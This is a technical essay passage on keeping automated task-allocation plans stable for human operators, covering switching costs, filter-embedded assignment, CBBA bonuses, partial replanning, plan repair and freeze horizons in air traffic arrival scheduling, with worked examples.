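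Participants gave Tuesday's forecast at least six times as much weight as Monday's when estimating the snowfall. That is sensible because weather forecasts generally improve as the day approaches. Giving a newer plan more weight is also sensible when the plan changed because a new target appeared, but not when noise caused the change.

### Holding on to a bad plan

The snow experiments show how designers could keep an operator's trust by making a planner change its plan as rarely as possible, even if this made its plans worse. Suppose a forecaster could repeat Monday's forecast and be right 50% of the time, or change it and be right 70% of the time. Based on the ratings from the third experiment, average trust would be 3.4 for repeating the forecast and 3.1 for changing it, so the forecaster would be trusted more for the less accurate choice. The other two experiments give the same order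 by smaller margins.

This calculation treats each forecast separately. Burgeno and Joslyn cite earlier research in which distrust caused by errors lasted long after accuracy had improved, so the forecaster who changed might end up more trusted over a whole winter. They advise forecasters to update, but their direct comparison is between a changed forecast that proves right and an unchanged one that proves wrong, and a forecaster doesn't know in advance which forecast will prove right.

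Operators can also trust a vehicle planner too much because its plan is steady. If the planner keeps sending a boat to a target that has already moved out of reach, the operator sees a steady plan and may rate it highly until the target is lost, even though they should lose trust sooner. High trust ratings are therefore a poor design goal unless designers also measure whether operators accept good plans and reject bad ones.

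An operator relies on the planner both to choose good assignments and to indicate where the vehicles will be, and frequent changes can still justify distrust of its indications. In the earlier example of two nearly equal allocations, constant switching barely lowered the average score, so the operator had little reason to doubt the planner's choices. But say the boat watched a bridge only under the better allocation. An operator who saw it there and promised a ground patrol that it would still be watching in two minutes would be wrong 39% of the time.

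## Filtering noise and charging for changes

An operator could make such promises more safely if the planner stopped responding to noise, but replanning less often doesn't achieve this. Starting in 2004, researchers at MIT tried to solve the problem by making the planner's choice depend on earlier plans as well as the latest estimates.

The idea of filtering out noise came from control engineering. A thermostat that responds to every brief fluctuation in its sensor reading will switch the heating on and off all day, so engineers filter out the fast fluctuations and let slower ones through. Alighanbari, Bertuccelli and How (2006), in *A Robust Approach to the UAV Task Assignment Problem*, apply the same filtering to task allocation, where rapid updates would otherwise keep changing the plan. The MIT group also worried about how these changes would affect operators, but left operator workload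 out of the calculation.

### Making repeated changes expensive

An early version of the filter limited how often each part of a plan could change. It treated the plan as a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each target the vehicles would visit and a 0 for each they would not. A filter of length 3 let each entry change at most once every three replans.

In a small simulation, the planner chose two of four targets at each of 30 replans. Every target was worth 5 points, but the planner's estimates were noisy. If the errors were independent, each target would have entered or left the unfiltered plan about 14 times. A filter of length 3 allows at most 10 such changes, and one of length 5 allows at most 6.

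The filter prevented sudden changes, but noise still got through more slowly, much as it would with a longer replanning interval. A real change in a target's value could also take several replans to get through. The simulation could not be used to measure how much that delay would hurt performance, because any two targets were worth 10 points, with or without the filter.

The fuller method, called filter-embedded task assignment, replaced the limit with a charge. At each replan, the planner maximizes

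Σ cᵢyᵢ − Σ βᵢ|yᵢ − pᵢ|

Here cᵢ is the estimated value of target i, yᵢ is 1 if the new plan includes that target and 0 if it does not, and pᵢ is the same indicator for the previous plan. The difference |yᵢ − pᵢ| is therefore 1 if the target enters or leaves the plan, and βᵢ is the penalty for that change.

The charge depends on the target's history. At every replan, the planner also calculates the best plan without any charge and records it. It sets βᵢ by adding up the target's past changes across these unfiltered plans, giving the most recent changes the most weight.

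Suppose the penalty for adding or removing a target is 1 point if that target changed at the last replan, plus 0.5 if it changed at the replan before that, plus 0.25 if it changed at the one before that. A target that has stayed in the unfiltered plan throughout can be removed without penalty, but putting it back at the next replan would incur 1 point. If a target has switched at each of the last three replans, the next change incurs 1.75 points. The method therefore penalizes quick reversals more than responses to new developments. Larger weights make the plan more stable, and weights that fade more slowly also suppress slower fluctuations.

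Alighanbari's *Robust and decentralized task assignment algorithms for UAVs* presents this tuning from past changes as the method's distinguishing feature. The tuning needs no separate noise measurement, but it can't distinguish a noisy target from one that really moves in and out of reach every few seconds. Holding the plan steady is reasonable in both cases if the vehicles couldn't respond that quickly.

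Alighanbari and colleagues also combined the filter with robust planning, which favours plans that still do well when the estimates are wrong. A robust planner might count a target worth 100 points, give or take 40, as worth only 60, and choose one that is certainly worth 80 instead. Robust planning alone can make long plans too cautious. In the group's simulations, the combination improved the worst outcomes and limited churn, and Alighanbari reports that it outperformed either technique alone. The worst outcomes can improve while the average gets worse, so that result alone doesn't show that the filter has no downside.

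### A bonus for keeping a task

Bertuccelli and colleagues adapted the method to CBBA by adding a bonus instead of subtracting a charge. If a vehicle already has a task when the planner runs again, its bid for that task becomes

new bid = marginal gain + bonus

The bonus raises a vehicle's bid for the task it already holds and leaves its other bids unchanged. Suppose vehicle 1 holds a task, and noisy estimates now put its gain at 9.7 and vehicle 2's at 10.0. Without a bonus, the task would move to vehicle 2, but a bonus of 1.0 raises vehicle 1's bid to 10.7, so it keeps the task.

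Rewarding a kept assignment has the same effect as penalizing a dropped one. If six assignments could be kept, a plan that keeps all six gets two more bonuses than a plan that keeps four. Penalizing the second plan for its two dropped assignments would produce the same difference in score.

The bonus also preserves CBBA's condition of diminishing marginal gain, which requires that the gain from a task not increase as the vehicle takes on other tasks. The bonus does not depend on those other tasks, so it raises the bid by the same amount before and after the vehicle adds one. The auction therefore settles as reliably as it did without the bonus.

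However, CBBA's guarantee of at least half the best possible score then applies to the score with bonuses included. If six tasks each carry a 1-point bonus, the plan's value without bonuses could be up to 6 points below that half. This is unlikely to matter when bonuses are small, but a designer who raises them until the plan stops changing gives up much of the guarantee.

The test used two aircraft and three targets, with normally distributed noise added to the targets' scores. In one run without the bonus, the second aircraft kept switching between all three targets before settling on target 2, although target 1 was the best choice. With the bonus, it settled on target 1. In another case with the bonus, the assignments stopped changing by the fourth time step, and the targets were divided in the best possible way. Without it, the aircraft were still exchanging targets towards the end of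 the mission.

Bertuccelli and colleagues call these results preliminary. They don't report the average number of reassignments or the mission value with and without the bonus, so the test shows that the method can work but not how well it works on average. A mission in which the bonus kept a poor assignment in place would have been just as informative.

A larger simulation in the same paper supports the view that noise is an important cause of churn. Three aircraft pursued cars whose movements came from satellite-positioning records of 40 real cars, and the planner ran every 10 seconds. The aircraft's immediate plans did not churn much, even though nearby cars kept changing direction. The planner had exact positions for the cars and assigned them all the same value, but it gave nearby cars more weight than distant ones, which helped keep the next part of each route steady.

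### Smoothing, thresholds and switching costs

Despite its name, the filter-embedded method acts on the choice of plan and does not smooth the sensor readings. A designer can instead average each target's estimated value over several readings and leave the planner unchanged. This reduces noise before it reaches the planner, but the average takes time to reflect a real change. Averaging also doesn't prevent plan changes caused by late messages.

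Another option is to require a minimum improvement before adopting a new plan. *LAEI* (2026), a framework for controlling drone swarms from a mothership, applies this rule to pairs of drones. The mothership compares the total distance from two drones to their destinations with the total if they swapped destinations. It makes the swap only if that shortens the total by more than a fixed margin.

The margin also guarantees that the exchanges end if the drones and destinations stay still. Suppose the distances add up to 3,000 metres. Each exchange removes more than 50 metres from the total, which cannot fall below zero, so there must be fewer than 60 exchanges. This limit does not apply when the drones are moving, because the distances keep changing.

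A switching cost makes the amount of change part of the score:

net score = value of the new plan − cost × amount of change

The amount of change might be measured as the number of tasks that switch vehicles. Suppose the current plan is worth 200 points. One new plan is worth 204 and reassigns one task, while another is worth 205 and reassigns all six. If the planner requires an improvement of at least 3 points, both new plans qualify and it adopts the one worth 205. If it instead subtracts 1 point for each reassigned task, the new plans score 203 and 199, so it adopts the one that reassigns a single task.

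The 10% rule for prompts in OPS-USERS set a minimum improvement of this kind, but the rule in *LAEI* behaves more like a switching cost. It tests each exchange separately, so two exchanges must together save at least twice the margin.

How a designer measures change also affects which plans result. *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) compares a penalty on the total size of the changes with a penalty on their squares. If robots can divide their effort between tasks, moving all of one robot's effort and moving a tenth of the effort of each of ten robots both add up to a change of 1. Squaring leaves the first at 1 but reduces the second to 0.1, so the planner has a reason to disturb many robots slightly. The paper recommends the unsquared penalty because it tends to change only the few assignments a fault requires, which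 makes a reallocation easier to interpret.

*Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) penalizes each change in a defending vehicle's assignment by a weight multiplied by an estimated switching cost. Solving the full problem takes too much computation, so the working algorithm first assigns the defenders and then applies a simpler rule to prevent needless switches. The algorithm could therefore miss a plan that is slightly worse in the first step but needs far fewer changes.

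### The nearly equal allocations with a switching cost

In the earlier example, allocation A is worth 20.0 points and B is worth 19.8. The planner re-estimates these values every second, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. With a switching penalty of 1.0 point, the team changes allocation only if the other one appears to be more than 1.0 point better.

When the team is following A, it switches to B only if the errors favour B by more than 1.2 points, which has a probability of Φ(−1.2/0.71), or about 4.5%, at each replan. When the team is following B, it switches to A if the errors favour A by more than 0.8 points, which has a probability of about 12.9%. Over a long mission, the team spends 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 12.9), or about 26%, of its time on B.

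| Method | Changes of plan per minute | Time on the worse allocation | Average unbroken spell on the worse allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No switching cost | about 28 | 39% | 1.6 seconds |
| Switching cost of 0.5 | about 13 | 32% | 3 seconds |
| Switching cost of 1.0 | about 4 | 26% | 8 seconds |
| Switching cost of 2.0 | about 0.1 | 15% | 3 minutes |
| No switching cost, estimates averaged over 10 seconds | about 6 | 19% | 4 seconds |

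Like a longer replanning interval, the switching cost reduces the number of changes, but it also improves the choice of allocation. It filters out weak evidence, and the strong evidence that remains is more likely to be right. At a given replan, the team is about two-thirds as likely to leave A as to leave B without the switching cost, and about one-third as likely with a cost of 1.0.

The average value rises only from 19.92 to 19.95 points, not counting the flying saved when vehicles turn back less often.

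Averaging the estimates reduces changes almost as much as a switching cost of 1.0 and keeps the team on the better allocation more of the time. Averaging uses ten readings, while the switching cost uses one reading and the current assignment. But this advantage depends on the errors being independent. If a camera misidentifies the same target for a minute, a 10-second average will be wrong for most of that minute.

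The row for a cost of 2.0 gives the average over a long mission. In a 10-minute mission, the starting allocation would matter more, because a team that began on B would stay on B for about three minutes on average, even with the planner running every second.

### When a better plan really appears

Suppose the team is following A when a new target raises the true value of B to 20.8 points. Switching to B would now gain 0.8 points, less than the 1.0-point penalty for switching.

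| | Chance of changing to B at each replan | Average number of replans until the change |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy estimates, no switching cost | 87% | 1.1 |
| Noisy estimates, switching cost of 1.0 | 39% | 2.6 |
| Exact estimates, no switching cost | 100% | 1 |
| Exact estimates, switching cost of 1.0 | 0% | The team never changes |

With noisy estimates, the team usually passes over the opportunity at any one replan. But if the planner runs every second, the switching penalty delays the change by only about a second and a half. The team then follows the better allocation about 99% of the time, compared with 87% without the penalty. Holding the plan steady is still worthwhile if the opportunity lasts several minutes.

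The delay matters more if the planner runs less often or the opportunity is brief. At a 30-second replanning interval, the same switching penalty adds about 43 seconds to the average wait. If the vehicles can reach the new target only by turning at the next replan, the penalty reduces the chance that they turn in time from 87% to 39%.

With exact estimates, the rule makes the team permanently pass up 0.8 points, because the team can take the opportunity only if an error makes it look larger than it is. Better sensors would therefore make the rule worse unless the designer also lowered the charge for changes. Long-lasting errors fall between these cases, because repeated replans give the planner few fresh readings.

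Passing up 0.8 points is the right decision if changing plans uses fuel and time worth 1.0 point, but it is a loss if the 1.0-point charge was only there to suppress noise and the new target is certain. A designer could split the charge into two parts, always keeping the part for fuel and time and reducing the part for noise as the estimate becomes more reliable. For example, an operator's confirmation of a target could remove most of the noise part. The filter-embedded method does something similar for a new target, which adds no charge of its own because it has no record of changes.

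### What a change should cost

Wasted fuel is the easiest effect of a plan change to measure. *CC-OPI* (2026), a method for allocating tasks in drone swarms with limited communication, counts task reassignments and records the "wasted distance", the flight made useless by a reassignment. Dividing the wasted distance by the number of reassignments would give the average waste per reassignment. For example, if a swarm wasted 12 kilometres over 40 reassignments, the average would be 300 metres. At 1 point of fuel per kilometre, the charge for each reassignment would be 0.3 points.

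This average can overstate the right penalty for changing a plan, because it includes reassignments that were worth making. In the comparison, plans that never change have no wasted distance by definition, even if they send a drone to a target that no longer matters. Total distance and mission completion time, which *CC-OPI* also measures, help show whether the changes that wasted distance improved the mission.

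A designer must also avoid counting the same fuel twice when penalizing a change of plan. If the planner calculates each route from the vehicle's present position, the new plan's score already includes the fuel needed to reach the new target, and fuel already used is gone whichever plan the vehicle follows. The penalty should cover only what the score leaves out, such as a sharp turn or the risk that the plan will soon change back. Bertuccelli and colleagues' planner ignored changes of heading, and they planned to add a penalty for large ones.

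Lost time raises the same problem. *Reliability of Information Gathering under Dynamic and Stochastic Utility* (Radhakrishnan and Barker, 2025) schedules drones that search disaster areas and defines the switching cost as time or energy spent moving between locations. Its formula subtracts this cost from both the value of the schedule and the time available, which counts the cost twice if it represents only lost time.

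Radhakrishnan and Barker assume the switching costs in their worked example, where one drone chooses between three locations over 20 time steps and moving between them costs 1, 2 or 3 units. They report a best total of 162, but a drone that stayed at the second location throughout would collect 182 from the values they list. The example therefore doesn't show how much a switching cost improves a schedule. They also propose an algorithm that searches for the switching costs that give the highest total value. That may be a sensible way to tune an allowance for noise, but the time a drone needs to fly between two places should be measured.

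Operator attention has the least evidence behind it, since neither the OPS-USERS experiments nor the air-defence ones measured how much attention a single change takes. For example, if an operator needed 6 seconds to take in a reassignment and could create a search task worth 1 point in 20 seconds, each reassignment would use time worth 0.3 points.

That charge should apply only to changes the operator sees, and it would be too low for an operator who is already overloaded. It also covers both the interruption and the time spent reading the changes, which call for different rules. Looking away from other work takes about the same effort whether one task changes or six, which is a reason to require a minimum improvement before interrupting. More changes take longer to read, which is a reason to charge for each one.

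The experiment suggested earlier, in which some operators receive steadier plans than others but plan quality is about the same, could also be used to estimate how much to charge for the attention each swap takes. If operators who saw 40 extra swaps earned 4 points less on average, the charge would be about 0.1 points per swap.

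## Changing only part of the plan

A switching cost lets the planner reconsider every assignment but penalizes each change. A team can also limit change by reopening only part of the plan. When a new task appears, the vehicles can keep all their current tasks and fit the new one in, release them all and rerun the auction, or release a few and bid on those along with the new one.

Keeping all existing assignments is quick and leaves every task with its current vehicle, but it works badly when the best vehicle for a new task is already at its task limit and can't bid. Releasing all assignments gives the team the most freedom, but one new task can then produce a completely different allocation. Buckman, How and Choi (2018) developed a compromise, CBBA with Partial Replanning (CBBA-PR), in *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation*.

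### How partial replanning works

In CBBA-PR, each vehicle keeps a bundle, which lists its tasks in the order it added them. The vehicle begins a round of bidding by releasing a set number of tasks from the end of the bundle, normally those with its lowest bids. It removes them from its route and clears its record of who won them. It then bids as usual on the new task and on any released task, including those released by other vehicles, and the vehicles exchange bids until they agree.

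Vehicles must release tasks from the end of the list because each bid depends on the tasks added before it, which is also the reason for CBBA's own release rule. If vehicles released tasks at random, the team might never reach a conflict-free allocation.

One of these tasks may still come early in a vehicle's route, so partial replanning could take away a task the vehicle is about to reach, unless a freeze horizon protects it.

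The team can release the same number of tasks from every vehicle, or the tasks with the lowest winning bids across the team. If the vehicles had agreed on the old plan, they all have the same list of winning bids, so each can work out which tasks to release without communicating further. The number of bidding rounds is then at most proportional to the number of released tasks times the network's diameter. For a full rerun, the limit depends on the total number of tasks instead.

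Releasing the same number of tasks from every vehicle does not give this guarantee. A vehicle's only task may have attracted the highest bid in the whole auction, so releasing it could reopen every assignment.

To respond within a given time, the team can work backwards from that limit:

tasks to release = time available ÷ (network diameter × time per exchange)

The team could release 10 tasks if it had 3 seconds available, a diameter of 3 and exchanges that took 0.1 seconds each. It could also involve only a few nearby vehicles, which would reduce the diameter and let each vehicle release more tasks.

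Whether the extra speed matters to an operator depends on how fast the radio links are. Suppose the team has 80 tasks and a diameter of 3, and each exchange takes a hundredth of a second. By the same formula, a full rerun takes up to 2.4 seconds and releasing 24 tasks takes up to 0.7 seconds. Few supervisors would care about that difference. If each exchange takes a full second, a full rerun takes up to 4 minutes and the partial one up to 72 seconds. With fast links, the main reason to use partial replanning would be to keep the plan steadier.

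### Three vehicles and a new task

A small example shows how the three choices differ. The table gives the value of each task to a vehicle with no other tasks. Each task a vehicle already has lowers its bid for the next one by 2 points, because the vehicle will reach that next task later.

| Task | Vehicle A | Vehicle B | Vehicle C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 17 | 5 |
| 2 | 17 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 15 | 5 | 12 |
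| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 5 | 14 | 13 |
| 7 (new) | 20 | 5 | 5 |

Before task 7 appears, the auction gives tasks 1, 2 and 3 to A, tasks 4 and 5 to B, and task 6 to C. The plan is worth 84 points.

If the vehicles keep all their current tasks, A wins task 7 with a bid of 14, which is the task's value of 20 minus 6 points for the three tasks A already holds. A then has four tasks and C has one.

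If each vehicle releases the last task it added, tasks 3, 5 and 6 are open again. A wins task 7 with a bid of 16. A can now bid only 9 for task 3, so C wins it with a bid of 10. Tasks 5 and 6 return to the vehicles that had them before.

If the vehicles release all their tasks, A takes task 7 first. That lowers A's bid for task 1 from 18 to 16, so B wins task 1 with a bid of 17. B's bid for task 4 then falls from 16 to 14, and C wins that task with a bid of 15. C is now busier, so it loses task 6 to B, and B in turn loses task 5 to C.

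| Choice | Tasks released | Tasks that changed vehicle | Value of the new plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 0 of 6 | 98 |
| Release each vehicle's last task | 3 | 1 of 6 | 99 |
| Release everything | 6 | 4 of 6 | 100 |

The full rerun achieves the best possible score, 100, but moves more tasks than necessary, since two other allocations also score 100 and move only two of the original tasks. The auction misses them because its bids don't depend on which vehicle had a task before. A planner that compared whole allocations and subtracted even a tenth of a point per change would choose one of them.

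A full rerun doesn't always disrupt the plan this much. The auction in effect settles the highest bids first, so a new task can't disturb any task whose winning bid was higher than the highest bid on the new task. If task 7 were worth only 8 points to A, all six original tasks would stay where they were, and C would take task 7 for 3 points.

The team could release only the tasks whose winning bids were below the new task's best bid. This would produce the same plan as a full rerun, often in fewer rounds, but only if the original scores are still correct. If vehicles have moved since the last auction, their bids for the same tasks may have changed, so a task that isn't released may no longer be with the best vehicle.

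### What the simulations measured

Buckman and colleagues simulated eight aircraft with 80 tasks, each of which was a place to visit. Every task started with the same value, which shrank the longer an aircraft took to arrive. Eight times in each simulation, a new task appeared after the aircraft had agreed on a plan. The researchers tested each strategy on the same 100 random layouts. Partial replanning began by releasing 24 tasks, either the last three from each aircraft or the 24 with the lowest bids in the team.

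All the strategies needed the same number of rounds to agree on the original 80 tasks. Once a new task arrived, keeping everything took the fewest rounds, a full rerun took the most, and releasing the 24 lowest bids fell in between. Releasing three tasks from each aircraft took fewer rounds than a full rerun on average, but just as many in some simulations.

Buckman and colleagues measured plan quality by the rise in the team's score after it had taken on all eight new tasks. The full rerun generally did best, followed by partial replanning and then keeping everything. The results varied widely between layouts because even a full rerun only approximates the best plan. The paper charts the rounds and scores but does not state averages, so it is better evidence for how the strategies rank than for how much each one gains.

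The aircraft also had spare capacity, which favours keeping the whole plan. Buckman and colleagues expect the other strategies to have a clearer advantage when many vehicles are full, but they did not simulate that case.

They also didn't count how many tasks changed aircraft, the result that matters most for plan stability. Releasing the 24 lowest bids should move no more than 24 of the 80 tasks, or 30%, if the original scores still hold. The actual number could be much smaller, as in the example above, where only one of three released tasks moved.

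In one illustrated run, the aircraft took about a quarter of a second to assign a new task, and released tasks had no owner during that process. The display should wait until the vehicles agree before redrawing the map. Otherwise, the operator would see changes that never took effect.

### Replanning by one vehicle

Sometimes only one vehicle has a reason to change its plan, for example because a task has appeared right beside it. In standard CBBA, the whole team has to replan before that vehicle can reconsider all its tasks. Johnson and colleagues gave asynchronous CBBA an option that lets a single vehicle drop its whole task list and rebuild it while the others keep theirs.

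In the three-vehicle example, A would drop tasks 1, 2 and 3, take task 7, and then win back tasks 1 and 2. C would outbid it for task 3. The result is the same 99-point plan as before, and B's assignments don't change.

Local replanning can also change other vehicles' plans. The vehicle that drops tasks may outbid its neighbours for others as it rebuilds its list, and another vehicle has to take any task it gives up. Johnson and colleagues measured messages and how long the vehicles took to agree, so their tests don't show how far such changes usually spread.

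A local response also avoids stopping the rest of the team. *CC-OPI* contrasts its method with planners that halt the whole swarm mid-mission until all the vehicles agree on a new plan. Under such planners, a group of drones that has lost contact would never receive the order to halt, so it might overlook the new task or assign it to a drone when another group already has it. *CC-OPI* treats a new task as a local event like any other, so the drones that learn of it respond while the rest carry on.

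When a vehicle is lost, some reassignment is unavoidable, but it can be small. In one test, *Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) simulated the destruction of an aircraft after 50 seconds. Another aircraft fitted both of the lost aircraft's unfinished tasks into its existing sequence and completed seven tasks in all. The additions disrupted the order of the second aircraft's work, which a count of reassigned tasks would not show.

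### Repairing a plan or starting again

The same choice arises in automated planning generally, where software works out a series of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. When events upset a plan, the software can plan again from scratch or repair the existing plan. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared the two approaches in *Plan stability*, using a version of a planner called LPG. They found that repair kept more of the old plan and could also produce a new one more efficiently.

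They measured stability by counting the actions that appear in only one of the two plans:

distance = actions only in the old plan + actions only in the new plan

A lower distance means a more stable plan. In the three-vehicle example, suppose each assignment, such as "A does task 3", is an action. Reassigning a task then adds 2 to the distance, because it removes one action and adds another. The new task adds 1. The distance is 1 if the vehicles keep everything, 3 if each releases its last task, and 9 if they release everything.

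The measure leaves out much of what an operator might notice. Patrón and Birch (2009) point out in *Plan proximity* that it ignores order, so doing A then B counts as the same plan as doing B then A. They propose finding the longest sequence of actions that both plans share in the same order, then dividing the number of leftover actions by the total number of actions in the two plans. For A-B and B-A, the shared sequence has one action and each plan has one left over, so the difference is 2 ÷ 4, or 0.5. They combine this with a measure of how much the final outcomes would differ.

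The 2006 measure also treats all substitutions alike. Goldman, Kuter and Freedman (2020), in *Stable Plan Repair for State-Space HTN Planning*, object that replacing one truck with another on the same trip counts as much as replacing the truck with a boat. They prefer a measure based on file compression, in which two plans are close if a compression program can store them together in little more space than one alone. Small variations count for less under this measure, but a score of 0.2 would mean little to a supervisor, who would immediately understand "two tasks have moved."

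Two revised plans that differ from the original by the same amount can also affect other people differently. Babli, Sapena and Onaindia (2023), in *Plan Commitment*, consider agents that share an environment and have made bookings with one another. Their method tries to keep using the resources in the original plan, even if it has to change the actions. In their tests, this could reduce how often other agents had to revise their plans and how much time they lost. The earlier promise to a ground patrol that a boat would keep watching a bridge was a commitment of this kind.

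### Why repair can lose its advantage

Goldman and colleagues repeated the 2006 comparison under harder conditions, disrupting plans partway through instead of changing the situation before the plan began. They used 70 benchmark problems from three areas, with ten random disruptions each, and tested both LPG and their own planner. Repair kept the new plan closer to the old one with both planners, but it wasn't always faster.

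With LPG, repair was clearly faster than replanning on a set of problems about scheduling orders. On a second set, about planetary rovers, both methods averaged 0.02 seconds on 17 of the 20 problems. On the last problem, repair took 0.05 seconds and replanning took 0.04. A third set, about satellites, gave almost the same result. Goldman and colleagues think these problems were too easy to reveal a difference, which is plausible when both methods finish almost immediately. Many supervised teams may also see little difference, since their planners already find a new allocation within seconds.

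Repair saved substantial time with their own planner, but their text describes the saving as relative to the time needed to find the original plan. A planner that starts again halfway through a mission has less left to plan, so this comparison may overstate how much time repair saves.

Repairing a plan isn't guaranteed to have an advantage on harder problems either. Babli and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, in the worst case, modifying a plan is no more efficient than replanning from scratch in the current situation. A repair method has to identify which parts of the old plan still work, and it may try many small changes without finding one that is enough. The team would then still need a new plan.

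The stability of a repaired plan depends on where the original plan fails. Goldman and colleagues' planner divides each goal into a tree of smaller jobs and repairs the smallest branch that contains the failure. However, it also discards its detailed plans for the jobs that come after the repaired one in that branch. If the failure comes early, the planner may discard many later steps that would still have worked. A completely new plan could be closer to the original, particularly if the disruption was minor and the planner makes most of the same decisions again.

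Repair may also produce a worse plan. Babli and colleagues report that earlier research favours repair when the plan's total duration is not the main concern. A team that has to finish as soon as possible may therefore do better to start again. Small losses can also build up, because each repair preserves decisions made for an earlier situation. In the three-vehicle example, keeping everything loses 2 points for one new task, and several more tasks near A could make the imbalance much worse. A team could repair its plan during busy periods and run a full auction when the operator has time to review the result.

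### Recent allocation methods

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 limit replanning, but not all of them aim for a steadier plan. *Embedded Evaluation of Task Admission Coalescing in Decentralized Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) tests briefly holding new tasks and releasing them to the planner in batches. Four tasks that arrive within a few seconds might then cause one replan instead of four. The evaluation covers four allocation methods, five task admission rules and three arrival rates, and mainly measures the processor's workload and the delay before a robot reaches a task. Like a longer interval between prompts, batching should give an operator fewer but possibly larger changes.

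*Event-Triggered Adaptive Consensus for Multi-Robot Task Allocation* (2026) describes a version of CBBA designed to reach agreement with far fewer communication steps. A team can still agree quickly on a plan that changes every assignment, so fewer messages don't imply fewer reassignments.

Other methods act on the assignments directly. In *Exploiting Aggregate Programming in a Multi-Robot Service Prototype* (2026), a robot can take over a task from another only if that improves the score by at least a set percentage. The rule applies even to tasks already under way, so a robot may have to stop partway through one.

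*Integrating LLMs and Digital Twins for Adaptive Multi-Robot Task Allocation in Construction* (2025) fixes the assignments and schedules of tasks that robots have already started, so replanning does not interrupt them. For the remaining tasks, it penalizes changes in timing as well as changes of robot. This captures plan stability more fully than counting reassigned tasks, because people working beside the robots may need to know when a machine will arrive more than which machine it will be.

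The planner in *Progress-Based Fault Detection and Health-Aware Task Allocation for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* reconsiders its plan when a robot's health status changes, and otherwise only at a slow, regular rate. It can bar a robot with a confirmed fault from critical tasks, but a robot with only a suspected fault remains eligible, so a brief suspicion doesn't force the team to replace it.

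An allocation may fail to last even when no new task arrives. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication* (2026) compares five methods on a fixed set of tasks. With perfect communication, three of them produced a complete and lasting allocation in all 100 trials, and asynchronous CBBA did so in 98. The fifth, PI, reached a workable allocation in 97 trials but kept it in only 70. In the other 27, an operator who looked at the plan as soon as it appeared complete would have seen one that didn't last. These figures measure how reliably each method settles on an allocation, and can't be used to estimate how many assignments a new task would change.

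### Fewer changes and easier plans

The simulations by Buckman and colleagues, the planning tests by Goldman and colleagues, and the tests of asynchronous CBBA involved no human operators. Goldman and colleagues reasonably claim that radical changes after trivial upsets confuse users, but their experiments compare only the plans and the time taken to produce them. Most of this research aimed to save computation or communication. The approaches that also reduce the number of reassignments are promising methods to test with operators, but these studies did not measure how much they would help operators.

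The number of changes is an imperfect guide to how hard a new plan is to understand. If a vehicle breaks down and a spare takes over all four of its tasks, the distance between the plans is 8, but the operator can understand the change from one short message. If one tracking task moves from a boat 1 kilometre from the target to an aircraft 6 kilometres away, because the planner predicts that the boat will be needed elsewhere in ten minutes, the distance is only 2, but the operator may spend much longer working out why the task moved.

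## Freezing the near-term plan: the example of aircraft arrivals

People have time to adjust when the software moves a task that starts in ten minutes, but they may not if it starts in ten seconds. Partial replanning does not account for this difference, so a team may also need a freeze horizon, a set time before a task starts when the software stops changing its assignment automatically.

Airports have used freeze horizons for decades. Arrival software repeatedly recalculates when and on which runway each aircraft will land, and air traffic controllers have to carry out the plan by giving instructions to pilots.

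### How an arrival schedule becomes fixed

*Design Principles and Algorithms for Automated Air Traffic Management* (Erzberger, 1995) describes the scheduler in the Traffic Management Advisor, a tool that NASA developed with the US Federal Aviation Administration. It schedules aircraft that are still some distance from a "meter gate", a point on the edge of the airspace that extends about 35 nautical miles around the airport.

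Another program first estimates when each aircraft would reach its gate and the runway. The scheduler spaces the aircraft at least a minute apart at each gate and works out a landing order, normally first come, first served. It then delays aircraft as needed to keep them a safe distance apart on the final approach. Too much delay close to the airport would overload the controllers there, so the scheduler limits the delay there and assigns the rest to the airspace before the gate. Controllers receive a runway and a scheduled time for each aircraft and guide the aircraft to that runway on time.

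The scheduler computes a new schedule every 30 to 60 seconds. Without a freeze, an aircraft could receive 20 to 40 schedules during its last 20 minutes before the gate. Instead, its runway and place in the landing order stop changing when it is 17 to 25 minutes from the gate.

Controllers need that time, and the airspace, to carry out the schedule. Erzberger adds that they need the freeze at nearly the same point for every aircraft, within a minute or two. Freezing much earlier would also rely on worse estimates, since errors in estimated arrival times grow roughly in proportion to the flying time left.

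The scheduler therefore makes its final choice just before the freeze, for the first two or three aircraft in a window 2 to 5 minutes wide. If two aircraft come from different gates and two runways are available, they can land in two orders and on four combinations of runways, which gives eight possible schedules. The scheduler picks the one with the least total delay, including delays to aircraft up to about 10 minutes behind the freeze horizon.

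Freezing a plan also preserves any error in it. In the earlier example of two nearly equal allocations, a freeze at a random moment would have a 39% chance of committing the team to the worse one, or 26% with a switching cost of 1.0. Freezing a plan therefore does not replace filtering out noise beforehand.

### What controllers want from the sequence

European airports use similar software, called arrival managers. *Arrival Manager Implementation Guidelines and Lessons Learned* (Hasevoets and Conroy, 2010) collects experience with these systems for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization. An arrival manager typically adds an aircraft to its plan 150 to 200 nautical miles from touchdown. The aircraft's place in the sequence can change at first, then becomes more stable, and is finally fixed. Each site chooses where these phases begin. Some prefer to stabilize the sequence early,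 while others let the software adjust it until much later.

The leader of Norway's arrival manager project, Kristian Pjaaten, said controllers want the tool to be "stable, correct and strict when traffic builds up" but flexible at other times. This makes sense because a change in heavy traffic is more likely to affect the aircraft behind, and controllers have less time to deal with it.

A small change on the screen can also mean considerable work for the controller. The software may schedule a faster aircraft to land before one flying in front of it, but it does not check that the overtaking is safe. The controller has to do that and instruct both pilots. Airlines and airport staff may be relying on the published landing times, and Hasevoets and Conroy ask what a late change would mean for them.

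These guidelines are based on the experience of users and suppliers, not on experiments. Early users reported that arrival managers made the job much less demanding when controllers used them fully, though some of the work moved to controllers handling the aircraft earlier in the flight. Hasevoets and Conroy note that organizations don't usually set separate performance measures for these systems. That makes it hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from a stable sequence and how much from spacing aircraft sooner.

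*A Hybrid Tabu Scatter Search Algorithm for Simulation-Based Optimization of Multi-Objective Runway Operations Scheduling* (2025) states that rescheduling greatly increases tower controllers' workload, but this is a background claim rather than a measured result.

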